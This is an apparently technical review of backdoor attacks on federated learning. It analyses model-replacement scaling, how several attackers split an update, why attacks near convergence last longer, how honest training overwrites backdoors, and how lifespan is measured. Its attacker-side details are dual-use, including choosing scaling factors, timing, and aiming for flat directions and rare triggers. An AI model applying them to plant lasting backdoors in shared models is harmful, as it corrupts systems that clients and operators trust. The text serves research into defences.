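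The stage of training matters too. *Technical Report* (the short title of a 2022 paper on backdoor attacks that align the attacker with the whole client population) reports that a backdoor planted at convergence barely disturbs the main task, whereas an early one causes a sudden drop in main-task performance and a gradual recovery. Shi and colleagues found that attacks in the last few rounds did more harm to the main task than earlier ones. The findings are compatible if Shi and colleagues' result reflects the model's state at the end of training, because a late attack leaves honest clients few rounds to repair the damage.

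Differences in the quality of X and the size of the combined ρ therefore explain most of the apparent conflict. The 2018 result holds for an attacker whose data cover the main task, whose X stays close to G^t and whose ρ is near 1, but it does not hold for scaling in general. Measuring the main-task accuracy of X before scaling would separate the two causes of damage. If X is already poor, the attacker's training caused the damage. If X is good but the global model is poor, the scaling factor or the honest updates caused it.

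### Sharing one update, and guessing the factor

When several attackers take part in the same round and aim at the same X, their replacement fractions add up:

ρ = (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_k) η/n

When n/η = 100, five attackers who each use a scaling factor of 20 together achieve full replacement, and each submits an update one-fifth as large as a single attacker would need. Bagdasaryan and colleagues split the update this way among attackers selected in the same round in their main model-replacement experiments, and showed that this can also make the submissions harder to detect.

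To divide the update correctly, the attackers must know how many of them the server has selected. If they plan for five and the server picks two, ρ is only 0.4. If they don't divide it at all, they overshoot. Xie and colleagues had all their attackers send fully scaled updates in one round. On the image datasets, four attackers with γ = 100 would have had a combined ρ of about 4, which puts the global model past X by three times its starting distance from X. Main-task accuracy collapsed and the backdoor worked poorly. The loan attack also failed, but each attacker there used a factor of only 30, so overshooting is a less convincing explanation for that failure.

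An attacker may also not know n or η. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that the attacker could find a suitable γ by trial and error, raising it each round and checking the global model's backdoor accuracy. The server would have to select the attacker repeatedly, which rarely happens to a single client. In their Reddit setting, the server picked 100 of 83,293 clients per round, so any one client would take part about once in 833 rounds, or 12 times in the 10,000 rounds of training. Trial and error is more realistic for an attacker who controls many clients.

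Because partial replacement often works, the attacker doesn't need the exact scaling factor. Guessing half the correct factor gives ρ = 0.5, which may be enough for the backdoor and carries little risk for the main task. Guessing twice the correct factor gives ρ = 2, which might be acceptable for the word predictor but might not be for an image classifier.

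## Why does the attack work better when training has nearly converged?

The derivation of the attack leaves out H, the sum of the honest updates, so even with the full scaling factor, the new global model differs from X by (η/n)H. This error matters a great deal early in training, when H is large, and much less near convergence. Honest updates continue to move the model in the rounds after the attack, so the stage of training also affects how long the backdoor lasts.

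### How the honest sum shrinks

Imagine that every honest client in the system trained the current global model. The average of their updates is the common part, c, which is the change that the clients' data call for collectively. Each client's update is then c plus an individual part, d_i, which reflects whatever is peculiar to that client's data. By construction, the individual parts average to zero over all honest clients. If one attacker and m − 1 honest clients take part in a round, the honest contribution is

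(η/n) H = (η/n) [(m − 1) c + Σ d_i]

The common parts all point in the same direction, so 99 clients contribute 99 times c. The individual parts point in different directions. If they are independent, the length of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of clients, so the sum of 99 is typically about ten times as long as a single one.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 99 honest clients each have a weight of 1/100 in the average and an individual part of length 2.

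- **Early in training**, the common part has length 1. Together the clients contribute 0.99 from the common part and 0.01 × √99 × 2, or about 0.20, from the individual parts. The two contributions are at right angles on average, so the total length is √(0.99² + 0.20²), or about 1.01.
- **Near convergence**, the common part has length 0.05. It now contributes only about 0.05, the individual parts still contribute 0.20, and the total is about 0.21.

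The combined honest contribution falls to a fifth of its earlier size, although a single honest update shortens only from about 2.24 to 2.00. Cancellation between honest updates is therefore enough for the attack to work, even if each update stays long.

The number of clients also matters. With ten clients per round and plain averaging, the nine honest clients would contribute about 0.60 near convergence, because the individual parts of their updates cancel less well when there are fewer of them. The 2018 CIFAR-10 experiment also had ten clients per round, but its server moved only a tenth of the way to their average. With the illustrative lengths, that would reduce the honest contribution to about 0.11 early in training and 0.06 near convergence. A small server step therefore brings the global model close to X at any stage, as long as the attacker scales its update to match.

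### What uneven data do to the cancellation

The square-root rule assumes that the individual parts are independent. This is roughly true if the server picks clients at random from a large population, however uneven their data are, because each client is drawn separately from a population whose individual parts average to zero. Uneven data do make the individual parts longer, so more is left over after they cancel.

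The assumption is less likely to hold when clients aren't selected at random. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (Charles, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) notes that participation in phone-based systems often depends on which clients are available, which the server doesn't control. If most of the phones available at a certain hour belonged to speakers of one language, their individual parts would tend to point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this alignment. It is 0 for two updates at right angles and 1 for two that point in the same direction. In the illustration, an average similarity of only 0.05 between individual parts would raise their contribution from 0.20 to 0.48.

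Charles and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between whole client updates falls close to zero after a few rounds of federated averaging. This suggests that individual parts dominate single updates from early on, but the common part may still matter when the updates are combined. In the illustration, the similarity is 0.2 early in training, when the common part supplies nearly all of the honest contribution. Even at 0.01, the common part would contribute as much as all the individual parts together.

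They also found that the honest sum can jump without any attack. When they trained a handwriting model with learning rates tuned for ten clients per round, 80% of the trials with 800 clients failed, compared with none of those with ten. They counted a trial as failed if training accuracy dropped by at least half in a single round, and the average update became much longer in every failure. They attribute these failures to clients whose data fit the current model badly. A similar jump in the attack round could move the global model far from X, although limiting the length of client updates prevented the failures.

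Uneven data might also stop the common part from shrinking to zero. *SCAFFOLD* (2019), which proposes a correction for client drift, explains that each client trains towards the model that suits its own data best. The average update therefore points towards the average of those models, which may differ from the best overall model, so the common part may not be zero even at the best overall model. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) measured this leftover movement and found that it can be very small in many practical applications. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) describes the effect of non-IID data on federated averaging as "not fully settled".

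The attack depends more on whether the model has stopped moving than on whether it has reached the best overall point. If training with fixed learning rates settles anywhere, it must settle where the common part of the updates is close to zero, because otherwise the model would keep moving. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) shows this in an experiment with two clients over 1,000 rounds. The length of their average update went to zero whether or not their data conflicted. The separate updates also shrank when the data were compatible (one client held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9), but when the data conflicted, the longer of the two stopped shrinking and even grew. The updates could cancel completely because there were only two clients and both were present, whereas a random sample from a large population would leave some residue.

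### Two effects of timing

Timing first affects how closely the new global model matches X. If X lies at a distance of 1 from G^t, the illustrative honest contribution moves the new global model off X by about 1 early in training, which is as far as the attack was meant to move it, and by about 0.2 near convergence. The backdoor can survive this displacement, since much of it may be in directions that have little effect on the model's outputs for the attacker's chosen inputs.

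The second effect is that, near convergence, honest clients move the model less in the rounds after the attack. The common parts of their updates add up across rounds as well as within them, while the individual parts continue to cancel as new clients are selected. Suppose that 100 honest clients take part in each of the ten rounds after the attack, and that the common part keeps its size and direction. They would move the model a distance of about 10 early in training and about 0.8 near convergence. The early distance is about twelve times the later one, compared with five times in the attack round.

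Timing should therefore matter more for the backdoor's survival than for its insertion. Repeating the attack can also make timing matter less for survival, because each repetition renews the backdoor, while a single-shot backdoor has to withstand every later round. Experiments on timing are hard to compare without knowing whether they measured insertion or survival.

### Inserting one backdoor at different rounds

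Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the effect of attack timing on the word-prediction task, using the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor. They trained the model for 10,000 rounds, made single-shot attacks at different points, and tracked backdoor accuracy after each. Backdoors inserted in the very early rounds faded quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

The paper describes round 1,000 as "90% of training time", which is confusing because only a tenth of the 10,000 rounds have passed by then. The phrase makes sense if it refers to the 9,000 rounds that follow, in which case "near convergence" covers most of the run. The attacker can't choose the round in which the server selects a compromised client, but on this reading a random round would have a nine in ten chance of falling in the favourable period.

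The proposed explanation matches the split between the common and individual parts of clients' updates. Early in training, all clients' updates reflect shared patterns such as frequent words, so the combined update is large and overwrites the weights that carry the backdoor. Later updates reflect peculiarities of each client's data and mostly cancel. This is plausible, but the experiment tracked backdoor accuracy, not the size of the honest clients' combined update, so it doesn't rule out other causes. For example, the weights of a half-trained model might be easier to change in general.

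The result also comes from one backdoor on one task, and that choice favours the attacker. In this model, clients update the weights of a word only if it occurs in their own data, and few Reddit users write about Astoria. An image classifier has no weights that are updated so rarely, so its backdoors might change from short-lived to long-lasting later in training or more gradually.

Early attacks can still do harm, even if the backdoor is short-lived. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that people may start using a model before it converges if it is already accurate enough.

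### Boosting from the first rounds

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues attacked models long before convergence and succeeded within a few rounds. In their main experiments, they split Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, evenly and at random between ten clients, all of which took part in every round. One malicious client tried to make the model label a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker. It trained on that goal alone and multiplied its update by ten, a step they call explicit boosting. Training stopped when the model reached 91% accuracy or after 40 rounds, whichever came first.

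From the third round on, the global model was highly confident in the wrong label but still became accurate on other pictures. Without boosting, the attack failed even when the malicious client added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture to its data. Dilution therefore protects the model early in training too, but scaling can overcome it even then.

The researchers also tested what happens when the attacker tries to account for the honest updates instead of ignoring them. Their attacker assumed that the other clients would contribute the same as in the previous round, and trained from the model that this would produce. The global model's confidence in the wrong label was:

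| Round | Honest updates ignored | Honest updates estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The estimate helped most in round 2. This is some of the most direct evidence that dropping the honest sum weakens an early attack, although the gain would have shrunk anyway as confidence approached 1. But simply subtracting the estimated honest contribution from the finished update lowered the attack's success and interfered with training. The exact replacement formula includes that subtraction, so an attacker with only a rough estimate of H may do better to drop the term than subtract it.

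Early boosting lowered main-task accuracy from 84.8% to about 80% on a second task, predicting from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Accuracy also fell when the attacker targeted ten Fashion-MNIST pictures at once. This attacker trained only on its own goal, so its X was probably poor at the main task.

With ten clients, the attacker took part in every round, so there were no rounds in which only honest clients trained and could overwrite the backdoor. Bhagoji and colleagues also tested 100 clients, of which the server picked ten at random each round. Over the maximum of 50 rounds, the attacker would have taken part about five times. The backdoor was missing after some of the rounds with only honest clients, but it was present at the end of training.

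Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the boosting makes the model forget the backdoor, so the attacker has to take part in every round. They argue that an attacker should lower its learning rate instead. The 100-client run supports part of this objection, because the backdoor did disappear at times, but it also shows that taking part in every round isn't strictly necessary. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the boosting as a higher learning rate on the backdoored examples, whereas the explicit attack trains first and then multiplies the finished update. Model replacement does the same, so the multiplication alone can't explain why one backdoor faded and the other lasted.

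Several other differences might explain the forgetting. The boosted attack happened early in training and left out the main task. The data were IID, so many honest clients had correctly labelled sandals to train on, while no honest client in the 2018 image experiments had a picture with the backdoor feature. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the forgetting was due to timing.

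### Does replacement require a converged model?

Bhagoji and colleagues claim that model replacement "is ineffective when the model has not converged". Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that the attack works in any round but is more effective close to convergence. Wang and colleagues say the attack requires a model close to convergence and near-perfect knowledge of the system's parameters.

Both conditions suit exact replacement, but they are stricter than a backdoor needs, because partial replacement can also plant one. The boosted Fashion-MNIST attack worked within three rounds of the start of training, and Wang and colleagues themselves found that attackers who took part very rarely could still insert an edge-case backdoor gradually if training went on long enough.

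Their assumption that honest clients return almost unchanged models is also stricter than the attack requires. In the two-client experiment with conflicting data, both clients kept changing the model substantially, yet the average update still went to zero. A system with very uneven data could fail this test of convergence and still be vulnerable to model replacement.

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, also describe clients that wait until the model is near convergence before replacing it. They consider this less realistic than poisoning over many rounds, because replacing the model undetected typically requires privileged access and precise control over how the server combines updates. The 2018 attack worked without such control, but it needed a suitable scaling factor, a server without effective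 checks on updates, and selection in a favourable round.

### Later experiments on the starting round

More recent studies have varied when the attack starts, mostly with attacks other than single-shot replacement. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) comes closest to a full sweep of start times. Its experiments trained a ResNet-18 on IID CIFAR-10 data and started poisoning at points between round 1 and round 450. The model converged after about 200 rounds. Starting at round 100 already gave a high success rate, and the best range was from round 100 to round 200. The paper concludes that the model only needs to be roughly converged.

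Starting later than that gave worse results. The researchers suggest this is because poisoning continues in every round after the attack begins, so a late start leaves fewer poisoned rounds. The decline therefore may not contradict the 2018 finding. The starting point also determined which version of the model they used to design the trigger, so their results combine the effects of training stage, attack length and trigger quality.

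*SPA* (2025) compared two attacks of ten consecutive rounds each, one starting at round 2000 and the other at round 2090. Both backdoors worked well and lasted, which the paper attributes to its method of aligning the backdoor with features the model already uses. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of convergence, because both attacks came late in training and within 100 rounds of each other.

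Two studies of ordinary data poisoning found that late attacks were clearly more effective. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), malicious clients relabelled all their examples of one class. The model recovered quickly if they did this only before round 75, but if they did it later, the final CIFAR-10 model recognised about 10% fewer examples of the class than an unpoisoned one. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-10, poisoning the last 60 of 200 rounds damaged the final model more than poisoning the first 120. Attacks that started too late failed, however, because this kind of poisoning needs several rounds to take effect.

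These results do not show that late updates are harder to overwrite. Both studies evaluated the attacks on the final model, so the early attacks had been followed by many more honest rounds than the late ones. An early attack would look worse even if every round overwrote poison at the same rate. A fair test follows each attack for the same number of honest rounds, which is why the 2018 insertion experiment is more informative despite its narrow scope. But accuracy at the end of training is the right measure for an attacker who only cares about the version that the engineer ships.

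*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) gives a different account of timing for federated instruction tuning, in which clients together train a language model to follow instructions. It models the backdoor's share of the poisoned updates in three phases. The share rises early, while the language model still gets the backdoored examples wrong, then peaks, and then shrinks towards zero once the language model has learned them. Poisoned data therefore have the strongest effect early in training. This is compatible with the 2018 result because it concerns how strongly data poisoning trains the backdoor into the model, not how long the backdoor survives without further poisoning. An attacker who scales its update also sets that strength itself. Instruction tuning normally starts from a model that has already learned general language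 patterns, so its early rounds are not comparable to the early rounds of training from scratch.

### Critical learning periods

Early backdoors fade quickly, but research on ordinary federated training has found that some early damage is permanent. Yan, Wang and Li (2021), in *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, trained image classifiers with 64 clients, of which the server picked 12 per round. The clients started with only part of their data, for example 30%, and later switched to all of it. On CIFAR-10, if they had not switched by about round 20, final accuracy was lower however long training continued. This happened with IID and non-IID data, and also with a constant learning rate.

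Yan and colleagues limited every client's data over many rounds, whereas a single-shot attack makes one unusual change in one round, after which honest clients train normally. Early training can determine what a model learns overall even if some changes made during that period don't last.

Yan and colleagues made measurements that may help explain why early backdoors fade. They tracked a version of Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the model's outputs. It rose sharply early in training and began to fall when accuracy levelled off. If the outputs for the attacker's chosen inputs follow the same pattern, early honest updates would overwrite a backdoor faster, both because the part they share is larger and because a change of the same size alters the outputs more. This is a conjecture, since Yan and colleagues planted no backdoors.

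## Why does the backdoor fade after the attacker leaves?

Once the attacker leaves, every update comes from honest clients, who train only for the main task. Their data contain no examples that train the model to produce the attacker's chosen output, so when a change to the weights damages the backdoor, later training provides no signal to repair it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, compare this overwriting to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier task while it trains on a later one. The global model trains for the main task in every round but for the backdoor only in the attacker's rounds. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for forgetting, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried it and saw no improvement, probably because the penalty has to apply during the later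 training, which honest clients carry out.

### From one weight to a half-life

Weights keep their values until somebody changes them, so the backdoor would not disappear just because honest training does not reward it. In *Neurotoxin*'s one-weight argument, the attacker's value can be erased only if the honest clients' best model also uses that weight. If it does, and each honest round has the same independent chance q of erasing the value, the value survives t rounds with probability (1 − q)^t. At q = 5%, this probability falls below one half after 14 rounds.

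A real backdoor depends on many weights, and honest updates usually shift a weight slightly instead of resetting it. A linear model describes this gradual loss better. Let b_t be the backdoor's displacement t rounds after the attack. This is the distance, along the direction that carries the backdoor, between the global model and the point that honest training alone would have reached. If honest clients remove the same fraction a of the displacement in every round, then

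b_{t+1} = (1 − a) b_t, and so b_t = (1 − a)^t b_0

The half-life is ln 2 / −ln(1 − a) rounds, or about 14 rounds for a = 0.05 and 138 for a = 0.005. Both values of a are illustrative rather than measured.

Backdoor accuracy can stay near 100% for a while and then drop quickly, even though the displacement shrinks smoothly. In the earlier example of a green car, "bird" led "car" by −4 + 8ρ points, which is 4 points after full replacement. The output returns to "car" once half the displacement has gone, which takes one half-life. If the attacker had trained X until "bird" led by 12 points, the output would change back only when a quarter of the displacement remained. That takes two half-lives, or about 27 rounds at a = 0.05 and 277 at a = 0.005.

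### What sets the rate of decay

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, derived a more general version of this decay. (This is not the Sun who wrote *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*) They define the effect of an attack as the difference between the global model's weights and the weights it would have had without the attack. They then ask how honest training carries that difference from one round to the next. For plain averaging, equal datasets and a single training step per client, their recursion becomes

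δ_{t+1} = [(1/m) Σ (I − λC_i)] δ_t

- δ_t is the difference across all the weights at once.
- λ is the learning rate that clients use in their own training, as distinct from the server's η.
- C_i is a matrix of curvatures for client i (its Hessian). It describes how quickly the slope of the client's loss, the error that training reduces, changes as the weights move.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ_t unchanged.

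When clients take several training steps, the recursion multiplies together one such bracketed factor per step. The recursion is a first-order approximation, so it is most reliable when the attack has changed the weights only a little.

The linear model is the special case in which every client's loss has the same curvature h along the backdoor's direction. Each round then multiplies the displacement by 1 − λh, so a = λh. Honest training pushes a displaced weight back where the loss curves steeply, because the displacement makes the main task noticeably worse. If the loss is flat, h is zero and honest training leaves the displacement in place.

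Sun and colleagues tested this account on Fashion-MNIST. In each attack round, five malicious clients joined five honest ones and taught the model a wrong label for chosen images. The researchers multiplied the curvature matrices of the next round's honest clients by the displacement. For the first attack, in round 5, the result was 3.56, and honest training quickly removed the wrong label. For nine later attacks, the result was between 0.00 and 0.07, and the wrong label generally lasted until the next attack.

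This fits the theory, but the only attack with a high value was also the earliest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of curvature from that of the stage of training. The product would also be small if the later displacements were shorter. The researchers got more convincing evidence when they trained the malicious clients to keep the product small. The value in round 5 fell to 1.06, and the wrong label lasted longer.

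The theory also led to a defence in which honest clients add random noise to weights whose curvature appears close to zero. This removed the attack's effect within one round on IID data and within five on non-IID data, while reducing main-task accuracy by less than 5%. Adding noise to all the weights reduced accuracy by a similar amount but took more than five rounds on IID data and more than ten on non-IID data. The difference supports the claim that lasting effects lie in flat directions. However, the defence requires honest clients to run modified training software.

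Few directions are perfectly flat in practice. Many training set-ups include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so also shrinks any difference between the poisoned and unpoisoned models. With Lachnit and Karame's default learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, this alone would halve the difference in about 13,900 training steps if one ignores momentum.

A single value of a is also too simple for a backdoor that relies on several directions. Suppose that half of the lead of "bird" comes from a direction with a = 0.05 and half from one with a = 0.005. After 50 rounds, the first half has shrunk to 8% of its original size and the second to 78%, so the backdoor weakens quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

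### The curves after the single-shot attacks of 2018

In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoor accuracy fell after the attack and then rose again without further poisoning, whereas in the linear model the backdoor can only fade steadily. One of the two reasons they give for the rise is that the loss of a neural network is not convex, meaning that it has many separate low regions instead of one.

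The second reason is the attacker's low learning rate. It started at 0.05 and fell tenfold after every two passes over the data, while honest clients used 0.1. The attacker therefore found a backdoored model X very close to the global model G^t, and most models very near X do not contain the backdoor. Honest clients took larger steps and moved the global model out of the small region where the backdoor worked. But the attack had already shifted the model toward the backdoor, so honest training was likely to settle on a model that included it.

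The explanation for the drop is plausible, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that a higher attacker learning rate prevents it. The explanation for the recovery, that honest training probably returns to a backdoored model, is weaker because it gives no reason why this should happen when no honest client has any pictures with the backdoor feature. The first honest updates may have disturbed weights that both tasks depended on, and backdoor accuracy may then have recovered as the main task settled. The small test set may also exaggerate the swing. Its images all came from three pictures, so a changed prediction for one picture could move backdoor accuracy by about a third.

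The word-prediction backdoors did not show this drop. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the difference to word embeddings (weights that each belong to a single word), which make up 94% of the word-prediction model's weights. Few honest clients update the embeddings of a rare trigger, so these usually keep the values the attacker gave them.

In the linear model, suppose that the clients who use a word would on their own remove 5% of its displacement in a round, but only one client in 100 uses it. The other 99 return that word's weights unchanged, so averaging cuts a from 0.05 to 0.0005, and the half-life grows from 14 rounds to about 1,386. Averaging dilutes the few corrective updates just as it normally dilutes the attacker's, so the backdoor lasts longer.

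The remaining 6% of the weights, about 600,000, process every sentence. Honest clients change them in every round, which may explain why word backdoors still faded.

### Why backdoors on rare inputs last longer

In the 2018 single-shot tests on CIFAR-10, the backdoor for cars in front of striped walls lasted better than the one for green cars, although the attacker trained it on only a third as many pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars resemble the honest clients' data more closely, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite that backdoor.

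In word prediction, backdoors faded faster if the trigger was a common phrase or the target was a rare word. The example "like driving" followed by "Jeep" has both a common trigger and a rare target, but it still worked for more than 20 rounds. The proposed explanation is that common phrases also occur in honest clients' posts, where other words follow them, while the network is more likely to memorise an unusual phrase with a common target word as a signal. These are hypotheses based on a handful of backdoors, and testing the effect of rarity alone would require varying the trigger and the target separately.

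In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) came closer to a controlled test. They replaced a CIFAR-10 model at round 3000 with one that labelled cars in front of striped walls as birds. They then removed one class of images at a time from the data of the honest clients who trained afterwards. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed ordinary cars and faded sooner when they removed birds. Removing any other class made little difference.

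Dai and Li argue that ordinary cars look much like the attacker's cars but carry the correct label, so training on them shifts the model's predictions for the attacker's cars back towards "car". Honest clients' pictures of birds can instead help preserve the backdoor, because training on them reinforces features that the model associates with the target label.

The experiment probably overstates both effects. If no client has pictures of cars, the model may forget the class "car", and it would then be unlikely to go back to labeling the attacker's pictures as cars. If no client has pictures of birds, the model may stop labeling any picture "bird", including the attacker's. A fairer test would reduce the number of car or bird pictures instead of removing the whole class.

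The most direct form of overwriting occurs when honest clients hold the targeted inputs with correct labels. Wang and colleagues tested this on five image and text tasks, giving the attacker all, half or a tenth of the edge-case examples and honest clients the rest. The attack weakened on every task as the honest share grew, though it was still fairly strong when each side held half. They believe that honest training "erases" the backdoor. But their attackers kept returning, so the results reflect the balance between repeated poisoning and honest correction and don't show how fast a backdoor fades once poisoning stops.

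Dao and colleagues found that edge-case backdoors generally persisted longer than fixed pixel patterns, although the result depended on the dataset. This fits the curvature account. If no honest client has pictures like the attacker's, changing the model's answer for those pictures barely affects any honest client's loss, so the loss is nearly flat in that direction. Sun and colleagues add that clients with only a few classes train only some of the weights, which leaves more flat directions. Non-IID data could therefore prolong a backdoor even if its trigger is not especially rare.

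The number of targeted inputs seems to matter too. Sun and colleagues ran tests in which the server combined updates with medians or trimmed means. A wrong label for one image outlasted the ten rounds they allowed, but with ten images the effect mostly disappeared within five to nine rounds. They reason that a change affecting ten images is harder to fit into flat directions. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, though, because they counted the effect as gone when confidence fell below 50% for one image, and when accuracy fell below the model's ordinary error rate for ten.

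### A low server learning rate slows overwriting too

The averaging rule suggests another reason why the CIFAR-10 backdoors of 2018 lasted. An honest client that starts from a model with displacement b returns one with displacement (1 − a)b, so its update changes the displacement by −ab. The server adds up m such updates and multiplies the sum by η/n, which gives

b_{t+1} = (1 − a · ηm/n) b_t

The factor ηm/n, the size of the server's step towards the average, is 1 under plain averaging and 0.1 in the 2018 CIFAR-10 setting. A backdoor that would lose 5% of its displacement per round under plain averaging would lose only 0.5% in the CIFAR-10 setting, and its half-life would rise from 14 rounds to 138. About 62% of the displacement would remain after the 95 post-attack rounds that Bagdasaryan and colleagues plotted, compared with less than 1% under plain averaging. On Reddit, where the server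 moved about 96% of the way to the average, the same 5% rate under plain averaging would still give a half-life of about 14 rounds.

An attacker who scales their update by n/η cancels the server's small step, but honest clients do not scale theirs. Full replacement therefore inserts the whole backdoor in a single round, while honest training removes it at a tenth of the usual speed.

The claim that the CIFAR-10 setting favoured persistence is inferred from the algebra, because the 2018 experiments did not compare server learning rates. Dao and colleagues did compare them, using a fixed pixel pattern. A high rate helped the attack while it was under way but made the backdoor fade quickly afterwards. A low rate of 0.1, which in their convention matches the 2018 CIFAR-10 setting, slowed the attack but made the backdoor more durable. They recommend an intermediate rate of 0.4 to 0.6 for recovery.

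A server with an adjustable learning rate can speed up or slow down the overwriting of a backdoor without seeing the curvatures, except in flat directions, where there is no overwriting to speed up. This qualifies Sun and colleagues' conclusion that server-side defences cannot efficiently remove an effect already in the model because its survival depends on curvatures that the server can't see. Their recursion assumes plain averaging.

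A low server learning rate also slows learning of the main task. If the server moves the global model only a tenth of the way toward the average of the clients' models each round, ten rounds make roughly as much progress as one round of plain averaging. The CIFAR-10 backdoor may therefore have lasted many rounds without withstanding much honest training, and round counts are hard to compare between systems with different server learning rates.

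The clients' learning rate also matters, since a = λh. Lachnit and Karame found that it strongly affected the success of all four attacks they tested, and they continued training for another 4,000 rounds to assess persistence. Their main experiments cut the honest learning rate by 0.1% per round. If that schedule continued throughout the 4,000 rounds, the rate would fall to about 2% of its value at the start of that period, and overwriting would slow in proportion. They also checked their findings with a constant rate. This is a sensible precaution because a shrinking rate can make a backdoor look more durable than it would be if the rate stayed constant.

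### Lifespan

Researchers usually measure durability as a lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker's last one in which backdoor accuracy stays above a threshold. *Neurotoxin* sets the threshold at 50%. Its text counts to the first round in which accuracy drops below the threshold, while its formula counts to the last round in which accuracy is above it. Dai and Li use the formula's definition.

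The two versions give the same answer, to within a round, only if accuracy never recovers after falling below the threshold. Suppose accuracy first falls below 50% in round 5, rises above 50% again in round 15 and falls below it for good in round 80. The lifespan is about 5 rounds by the first version and 79 by the second. The drop and recovery on CIFAR-10 could produce such a gap. Counting to the last round above the threshold also makes the result depend on late fluctuations and on when the experiment ends.

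Liu and colleagues avoid thresholds by reporting backdoor accuracy a fixed number of rounds, such as 120, after the attack. This makes attacks easy to compare at that point, but it can't show whether the backdoor faded gradually or suddenly.

The choice of threshold can matter more than anything else about the measure. Kaur, Murali Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *STAIN-FL*, attacked a system in which four clients jointly trained a detector of unusual events in surveillance video. One client taught it to treat such events as normal if the footage was dark. All four clients took part in each of 1,000 rounds, and the researchers counted persistence in two ways. For one attack in which the malicious client poisoned only some rounds, the results were:

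| Threshold | Rounds until accuracy stayed below it | Rounds with accuracy at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 3 |
| 40% | 20 | 16 |
| 30% | 40 | 169 |
| 25% | 250 | 382 |
| 20% | Not within 919 | Not reported |

This backdoor would count as short-lived under the 50% threshold but might count as permanent under the 20% threshold. A value of 20 in the middle column means that accuracy stayed below the threshold from the first measurement window onwards. The rapid loss followed by a long tail resembles the decay of a backdoor that relies on several directions, which fade at different rates.

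The two counts conflict at the lower thresholds. If accuracy stayed below 25% after 250 rounds, it can't have been above 25% for 382 rounds. The first count probably uses a smoothed or averaged curve and the second uses individual runs. The difference affects the paper's main claim, stated in its abstract, that backdoor accuracy remained above 25% for an average of 336 rounds. That figure is the second count averaged over five versions of the attack. The average of the first count is 120 rounds.

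The long tail may also contain ordinary errors. Backdoor accuracy here is the share of unusual events in dark footage that the detector labels as normal, and even a clean detector would miss some of them. Kaur and colleagues interpret the tail as a sign that a backdoor can stabilise without disappearing. To support that reading, one would have to subtract an unpoisoned detector's error rate on the same videos.

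### Why reported lifespans differ so much

Published results range from about ten rounds to more than a thousand:

| Source | When the attacker took part | Setting | Reported persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neurotoxin*, baseline attack | At least 40 rounds | Word prediction, norm clipping | Below 50% after 11 rounds |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, "Jeep" | One round | Word prediction, no defence | Effective for more than 20 rounds |
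| *SPA* | Rounds 2000 to 2100 | Three malicious clients, no defence | Above 90% for more than 900 rounds |
| *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* | Within the first 400 rounds | Non-IID CIFAR-10, with a server defence called FLAME | Stable for more than 1,000 rounds |

These figures are compatible because they come from attacks at different stages of training, and inserting a backdoor near convergence helps it last. *PerDoor* (2022) also found that backdoors persisted longer when the attacker inserted them at a stable point of training than at a volatile one, though it compared only one insertion of each kind.

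The rarity of the input and the server's learning rate also differ, and both can change a by a factor of ten or more in the linear model. Norm clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set bound, also affects how long the backdoor lasts, because it limits how far a scaled update can initially move the global model. Suppose that a = 0.05 and that the output changes back when half the full displacement remains. A backdoor that starts at full displacement lasts about 14 rounds, while one that clipping limits to 0.6 of full displacement lasts about four, even though both may show similar backdoor accuracy in the attack round.

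Repeated attacks further complicate the comparison. An attacker who takes part for 400 rounds can rebuild the backdoor each time honest clients damage it, and may end with a larger displacement or one that lies mostly in flat directions. Persistence also depends on the attack method. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* reports that two older methods faded gradually under the same conditions in the experiment with 400 attack rounds.

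Some of the longest lifespans are lower bounds. The run in *SPA* ended at round 3000, 900 rounds after the attack window closed, so it can't show what would have happened later.

### What persistence after convergence means

Honest clients keep changing a converged model, but their updates no longer share much of a common direction. An attack partly restores one, because shifting the model in any direction where the loss is curved makes the main task slightly worse for many clients at once, and their updates then tend to reverse the shift. If a backdoor persists after convergence, this correction is weak, usually because the backdoor lies in directions that hardly affect honest clients' losses.

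Honest clients' updates also keep moving the weights. In the earlier illustration with 99 honest clients, the parts of their updates that did not cancel moved the model by about 0.20 per round near convergence. If these movements were independent and nothing pulled the model back, they would move it a distance of about 6 over 900 rounds, six times the distance between G^t and X in that illustration. Most of this movement would be in directions that don't affect the backdoor, but a backdoor that depends on a precise combination of weights could still fail eventually.

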